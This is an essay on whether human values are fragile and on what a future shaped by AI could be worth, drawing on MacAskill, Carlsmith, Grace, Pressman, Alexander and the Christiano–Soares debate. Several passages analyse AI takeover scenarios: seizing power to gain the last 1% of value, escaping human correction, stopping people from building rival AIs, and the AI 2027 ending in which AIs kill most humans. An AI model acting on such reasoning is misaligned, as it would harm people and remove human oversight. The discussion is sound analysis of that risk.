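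Multiplying the values of different goods works better than adding them when one good makes the others worth having. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) describe people who have good friends, enough money and good health but suffer from severe depression. Their lives might be much closer in value to an ordinary life than to the best lives, even though only one thing has gone wrong. Adding would treat the depression as one bad thing among many good ones.

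A mixed rule could allow for both kinds of case. It would add the square roots as before, then multiply the total by two numbers between 0 and 1, one for how fully anybody experiences these things and one for how varied they are. If an AI drops devotion and shares its resources equally among the other three, the total falls from 20 to about 17.3. If it keeps all four but nobody is conscious, the total is zero. If it keeps them with hardly any variety, scored at 0.1, the total is 2. The numbers are invented, but such a rule seems closer to what most people think than pure multiplication does. It is also compatible with Yudkowsky's view that only some losses ruin everything.

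Under this rule, losing any one of art, play, humour or devotion would be serious but would leave most of the value in place. A devout person might disagree about devotion, since for many believers it is the reason for everything else in their lives. They would treat devotion as a multiplier of the other values instead of one term in the sum, and we could not use the arithmetic to prove them wrong.

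### How far a good future could fall short of the best

Moorhouse and MacAskill use multiplication to argue that even a wonderful future could fall far short of what was possible. They call a future a eutopia if it has at least 90% of the value of the best future people could feasibly reach, and mostly great if it has at least half. They define these values by gambles, so a eutopia is more than twice as good as some other future if an even chance of eutopia or extinction is better than the certainty of that other future.

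In their toy model, the value of a future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future scores about 0.03 (0.5 to the fifth power), even though the average factor is 0.5. Three quarters of futures score below 0.034. A future at the 99.9th percentile scores about 0.48, and only about 1.5% of futures reach half that score.

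People living in such a future might not notice the missing factor. Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy people who are free to live almost as they like, in a peaceful civilisation that has restored the natural world. That civilisation could still treat digital minds badly. Other comfortable futures might consist of nearly identical lives when variety matters, or of machines that feel bliss but have no friends and make nothing beautiful. Moorhouse and MacAskill do not say which theory of well-being is right, and they point out that the error could go the other way. If only experience matters, a civilisation of artists and athletes would waste resources that could have produced far more bliss.

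Great futures are rare in the toy model partly because its factors are independent. In practice, a society that takes care over one important thing may take care over others, so more futures would do well on all of them. Moorhouse and MacAskill also admit that their definition by gambles has a consequence that is hard to accept. If they are right, we should prefer a 60% chance of eutopia, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of many futures that seem truly wonderful, though most people would surely refuse that gamble.

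Much of their case depends on value growing in proportion to the resources people use well. If it does, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve one 20-billionth of what was possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach. On that scale, the loss of all humour on Earth would be negligible. But most people who care about humour don't value it in proportion to how many galaxies contain it.

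One could instead put a limit on how good the future can be, but Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most views of this kind are demanding too, for a different reason. Suppose a single happy solar system gets halfway to the limit on good, and a miserable one gets halfway to an equal limit on bad. If good and bad are scored separately, a civilisation across billions of galaxies with one solar system's worth of misery has lost half of the value it could have had. On such a view, a huge civilisation without games might still do very well, because other goods would bring it close to the limit, but a little torture would spoil it. An AI that merely neglected play would therefore be much less dangerous than one that made people suffer.

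A future that falls far short of the best possible one can also still have value. Our own world, even without its cruelty and pain, might achieve only a tiny fraction of the value that is possible, but a birthday party in it is no less enjoyable because there could have been a billion better ones.

Even if few possible futures are great, a great one need not be hard to reach. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the next essay in the same series, compares great futures to aeroplanes. Very few ways of shaping metal produce something that flies, yet aeroplanes are common because engineers set out to build them. This is a good argument about a future that people steer, but it doesn't apply to a rogue AI, which would not be trying to reach a future that was good for people.

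### When small differences in values matter

Carlsmith separates several claims that people tend to combine when they say that value is fragile. The central one is that if two agents have slightly different values, and one optimises the future very hard for its own, the other will find the result nearly worthless. A separate claim is that agents with slightly different characters would still disagree after thinking everything through. Two sisters, one devoted to hymns and the other to football, might agree on everything after a thousand years of reflection. If so, neither would ruin the other's future, even if small differences that survived reflection would be disastrous.

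A further claim is that real AIs will optimise hard enough for small differences in values to matter. Carlsmith thinks the paperclip maximiser can mislead people here, since wanting paperclips is a large departure from human values. In ordinary situations, an AI that tried to be helpful, harmless and honest but had a slightly odd idea of each would probably behave much like an AI with the correct ideas. The two might behave differently only if the first AI searched through a vast range of unusual plans for the one that suited its ideas best.

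Carlsmith also considers whether having many powerful AIs with different values would help. It might not, because each could fill its share of the universe with a different thing of little value, such as paperclips or staples. Many people feel that a balance of power would be healthier than this. Carlsmith thinks this intuition is worth exploring, though he doesn't know of a strong argument for it.

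None of these claims is needed to explain why an AI might seize power. An AI that expected to get 99% of what it wanted from a world run by people might still take over for the last 1% if doing so were easy. When a takeover would be risky, it matters whether the AI's own values are fragile. If they are, the AI might find a future full of human art and games as empty as we would find one full of paperclips, and it would then have much more to gain from taking the risk.

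Carlsmith also applies the argument to people. Scott Alexander observes that different moral systems agree about everyday matters, such as giving to charity, but diverge wildly at the extremes. He jokes that religious morality, taken far enough, would have everyone spend all their time in giant cubes of semiprecious stone, singing songs of praise. A monk would enjoy some of this, but most churchgoers would not want to do it all the time. If every slight difference in values between optimisers were fatal, most people would be paperclip maximisers relative to one another. A person might even be one relative to who they were a year ago, before reading some book or falling in love.

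Carlsmith rejects this conclusion and thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximiser. That seems right, and it counts against the most general version of the fragility claim. It gives less reason to expect a good outcome from an AI, which may differ from people in ways that people do not differ from one another.

### Grace's doubts

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, questioned the fragility argument in 2019. She noted that its usual examples involve someone writing down what is good and forgetting something such as boredom or consciousness. Someone describing a face in writing might similarly forget to mention nostrils. A system that learned from photographs would also have an imperfect idea of a face, but most of what it took for a face would still look very much like one. She guessed that an AI that learned human values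 would make similarly mild errors.

One reader replied that it is hard to define a small error. Two ideas of play might look almost identical to an AI but quite different to the players, and nobody knows how to measure that difference as people would. Another reader pointed out that fragility means sensitivity to error, so it depends on the error and on what kind of system acts on it. A wrong idea of play may do much less damage in an AI that only advises people than in one that rebuilds the world.

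In that discussion, the readers sketched a way to make this more exact. Near the best possible state of the world, the loss from a small error of size *d* is roughly ½*kd*², where *k* measures how much people care about that kind of error. Suppose *k* is 2 for humour and 200 for consciousness. The loss from an error of 0.1 is then 0.01 for humour and 1 for consciousness, and doubling either error quadruples the loss. The formula covers only small errors, so it can't be used to estimate the loss when a value disappears completely. But it explains how people could reasonably think that value is robust against some mistakes and fragile against others.

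Grace also doubted that an AI with slightly wrong values would suddenly take over. The world is already full of people and corporations whose aims conflict with the common good, and laws and social pressure restrain them to some extent. If AI gained influence gradually, the outcome would depend on whether people corrected its errors faster than its influence grew. Even if people didn't correct every error in time, she thought the result might be a wondrous utopia, just not the very best one. This gives some reason to hope that no AI will go rogue, but less reason for hope if one does, because people could then no longer correct it.

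### Pressman's estimate

Pressman tried to estimate how likely AI successors are to be worth having. He started from Yudkowsky's more recent summary of a good future, in which conscious beings care about each other and have fun, and assigned probabilities to six traits.

| Trait of the successors | Pressman's probability |
|---|---|
| They are conscious | 0.80 |
| There are several distinct minds | 0.90 |
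| They care about one another | 0.99 |
| They get bored in a way worth having | 0.90 |
| They don't just stimulate their own reward | 0.80 |
| They keep seeking out new things to learn | 0.90 |

Multiplying these gives about 0.46. He lowered this to about a third because he had surely left some things out. He also put the chance that successors would feel they had a will of their own at 0.5, but excluded it from the product because he did not think a good future required that feeling.

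One reader objected that multiplying is correct only if the traits are independent. They probably are not, since a mind that keeps learning is also likely to get bored. Without independence, Pressman's six numbers imply only that the chance of having all the traits is between 0.29 (if the failures never overlap) and 0.80 (if they overlap as much as possible). His estimate is within that range, so the objection does not weaken it much.

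Assuming that the traits would go missing independently distorts another of Pressman's figures more. He multiplied the chances of each trait being absent to get the probability of a future in which nothing of value remains, and got 4 in 10 million. If the failures tend to occur together, this probability could be as high as 1% with the same six numbers, which is 25,000 times as large. Pressman said that 4 in 10 million seemed a little extreme and that people should not take his numbers literally.

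Some readers also objected that he had missed the point of *Value is Fragile*. If losing any one of the traits would ruin the future, what matters is the probability that at least one is missing, which is about 54% by his own figures. The chance of disaster may be closer to 54% or to 4 in 10 million, depending largely on whether one multiplies values or adds them. The higher figure seems fairer for consciousness, but a future without continual learning might still contain a good deal of value.

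The traits might not last, either. One reader accepted that AIs might start out conscious but thought a superintelligence that did not value its consciousness would later remove it, perhaps to save computing power. Even AIs with all six traits might not have art, humour or devotion. Pressman's argument about play is better. He thinks AIs that like having fun will want to have it together, and will then have to treat one another fairly enough for everybody to keep playing.

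### Civilisations with other values

Yudkowsky thinks that if things go well, the future will be full of beings who look nothing like us and pursue pleasures we could not share. In his view, valuable things exist because someone who values them makes them, and wanting the future to be strange and surprising is itself a human value. He expects that an AI that did not inherit this value would produce a dull future.

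Robin Hanson is less worried. According to Carlsmith, he criticises people who worry about AI for treating it as alien and wanting too much control over the values that will steer the future. Our descendants' values may also move far from ours, and few people think this would justify fixing those values now. The comparison has some force, since a Victorian would probably be appalled by modern comedy. But modern audiences still laugh, and a future in which nobody found anything funny would be a different sort of change.

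Scott Alexander's *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes two possible successors to humanity. In the hopeful story, robots and cyborgs spread through the galaxy and remember humans fondly. Humans could not understand their art, just as a caveman could not understand James Joyce's *Ulysses*, but it is beautiful in its own way. They argue about philosophy, form political factions and put up monuments to great robots of the past. In the other story, a paperclip maximiser kills everyone and erases all records of human history to use the atoms in them. Alexander expects something between the two, which he could regard as fine or catastrophic depending on the details.

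He thinks some human interests would survive almost anywhere, since even a paperclip maximiser would study physics. Art and music might not, particularly in an AI ruthlessly optimised for one goal. Like Yudkowsky, he considers the loss of consciousness the worst case and perhaps a total loss. He would also prefer successors who were distinct individuals to a single mind running many copies of itself.

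Erik Hoel, a neuroscientist and novelist, comes close to the opposite view in *How to prevent the coming inhuman future*, published in The Intrinsic Perspective. He argues that a future has moral worth for us only if we can recognise it as human, because our moral ideas stop making sense as civilisations become less like ours. For example, he asks what murder would mean to a digital mind that could make endless copies of itself. This is a good reason to be unsure about the worth of such civilisations, but it does not show that they have none, just as a caveman's failure to understand *Ulysses* would not make it a bad novel.

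The civilisation in Alexander's hopeful story seems valuable, and would probably remain so if its robots had no religion or never told a joke. But he would want people to fight back if a fleet of conscious aliens with hopes and dreams came to kill everyone and take Earth's resources, however advanced the aliens were. He would be most willing to accept AI successors that did not want to replace us by force. So a civilisation can be valuable without having our values and still have done a terrible wrong in coming to exist.

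### Whether a little care would be enough

A powerful AI might need to care only a little about people to leave them a good life. A card game needs a table and a few friends, and a monastery needs less energy than a modest factory. Only about one two-billionth of the Sun's light falls on Earth, so an AI that planned to use the Sun's whole output could leave Earth's share alone with almost no effect on its other plans.

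Whether slight care would achieve this depends on how the AI's values combine. As in the budget example, people would get nothing if the AI traded values at constant rates, but a small share if returns diminished. With the logarithms used in that example, an AI that gave human life one-billionth of the total weight would set aside one-billionth of the Sun's output for it, about twice the sunlight that reaches Earth.

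The alignment researcher Paul Christiano debated this with Nate Soares in 2023. Christiano thought that an AI might well care a little about people, much as people care a little about weaker creatures. He stressed that people care, at least to a small degree, about actual cows getting what those cows want, rather than only wanting cow-shaped things around. An AI that cared about people in this way, even very slightly, might choose to keep them alive because doing so would take so few of its resources.

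Soares doubted that even humans have this sort of kindness. He might pay five dollars to give every fish what it wants, but he would rather spend the money on satisfying the fish in a way that eventually taught them the meaning of friendship. His concern for fish is mixed up with his other values, and an AI's concern for people might be mixed up with stranger ones. He thought that very few of the many ways of caring about something like people would leave people living as they wished.

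Both men describe attitudes that people really hold. Many people would like to improve wild animals' lives in ways no animal has asked for, but a vet treating a cat usually tries to work out what is bothering it. Training on human writing might give an AI either attitude. Which one it gets matters more than how strongly it cares, because even a very small amount of the right kind of concern would be enough, while a large amount of the wrong kind might make things worse.

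On the related question of property, Pressman found it hard to believe that AIs would let people keep a disproportionate share of wealth once machines could make better use of all of it. One reader answered that even leaving people in complete control of Earth would take very little of the AIs' resources, so a tiny risk of unrest among the AIs might be reason enough not to take it away. But an AI might be more concerned that people could build a rival AI, and might want to stop them even if they used hardly any resources.

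*AI 2027* (2025), a fictional forecast by Daniel Kokotajlo, Alexander and three colleagues, gives an example of care gone wrong. In one of its two endings, AIs kill nearly everyone and later engineer human-like creatures, about as different from people as corgis are from wolves. These creatures sit in something like offices all day, reading reports on what the AIs are doing and excitedly approving of everything, which satisfies some of the leading AI's drives.

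The ending is fiction, and nobody knows how likely such an outcome is, but it closely fits Soares's worry. The AI still pursues something that resembles human approval, and has found an easier way to get it than pleasing real people. An AI with a similar attitude to play might replace the village hall's pensioners with creatures that were delighted by whatever game was easiest to provide. An AI with the concern that Christiano describes would ask the pensioners what they wanted, and would probably let them keep using the hall on Thursdays.
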